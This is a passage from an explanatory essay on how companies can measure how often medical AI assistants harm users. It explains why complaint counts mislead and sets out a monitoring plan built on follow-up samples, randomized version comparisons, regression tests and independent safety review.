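Suppose that Assistant A has 100 million consultations a year and seriously harms the user in 1 of every 100,000, while Assistant B has 10 million and seriously harms the user in 5 of every 100,000. If people report 2% of these harms, A will have 20 reports and B will have 10. B will look safer because it has fewer reports, even though its rate of serious harm per consultation is five times as high.

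Knowing the number of consultations would not be enough to calculate how often harm occurs, because the share of harms that people report is also unknown and can change. If reports double after a widely covered lawsuit, the assistant may have become more dangerous, or more people may have realised that they could complain. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, found evidence of several ways AI advice could cause harm, but no study that established how often it does.

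Professionals report few problems too. In the Nigerian study, health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half of them said at the end that it sometimes made mistakes. They had to fill in an explanation for each error they reported, which may have discouraged them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant adopted by 1,028 users at a European hospital. Voluntary feedback fell as its use became routine, so a drop in complaints did not prove that the assistant had improved.

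A story of benefit shows that an assistant can help, but not how often, and the bromide case has the same limit as evidence of harm. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow signal because of his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Individual reports are most useful for discovering unexpected kinds of harm. Few benchmark writers would have thought to ask about replacing salt with bromide. Developers can then add such a case to their tests and check every later version.

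### What a monitoring plan needs

To calculate a rate, a company has to define the population, for example every consultation in March in which an adult in Britain asked version 3 about new symptoms. It should record the number of these consultations and what the assistant advised. A total for "health questions" is less useful, because a question about vitamins carries much less risk than one about chest pain.

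The company then needs to find out what happened to a random sample of these users, including those the assistant reassured. Suppose it contacts 5,000 reassured users and 4,000 reply, of whom 20 (0.5%) had an emergency. People who are in hospital or have died can't answer a survey, so the rate may be higher among the 1,000 who didn't reply. If it were 2%, the rate among all 5,000 would be 0.8%. Hospital and death records, used with the users' consent where the law requires it, could reduce this uncertainty.

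The follow-up also needs a comparison group, as a user test does. When a new version is ready, the company can give it to a random half of users for a few weeks while the others keep the old one. This would show whether the change made outcomes better or worse, but not whether either version is better than no assistant.

The largest companies have plenty of users for such a test. If ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users arrived at a steady rate, it would take under three minutes to reach 59,000, or a little over two hours if only 2% agreed to follow-up. These users would probably have fewer serious events than clinic patients, so the test might need many more of them. But the main obstacle is learning what happened to them afterwards, which is easier for a clinic network like Penda.

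The company should also repeat its safety tests before any new version reaches users. AI Consult can switch to a different model with little change to the rest of the system, but the trial's results apply only to the version of GPT-4o it used. They also don't carry over if the instructions change, because the instructions determine when a red alert appears.

The tests should include unpublished cases and every serious failure that users have reported. Detecting a rise in under-triage from 10% to 15% takes about 680 emergency cases per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same cases. A small set of past failures is still worth running because it can reveal that an old fault has returned.

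Someone also has to be able to act on the results. In the Penda trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. A company could set its limits in advance, such as the rate of missed emergencies at which it would withdraw a version, and let a similar board check the figures.
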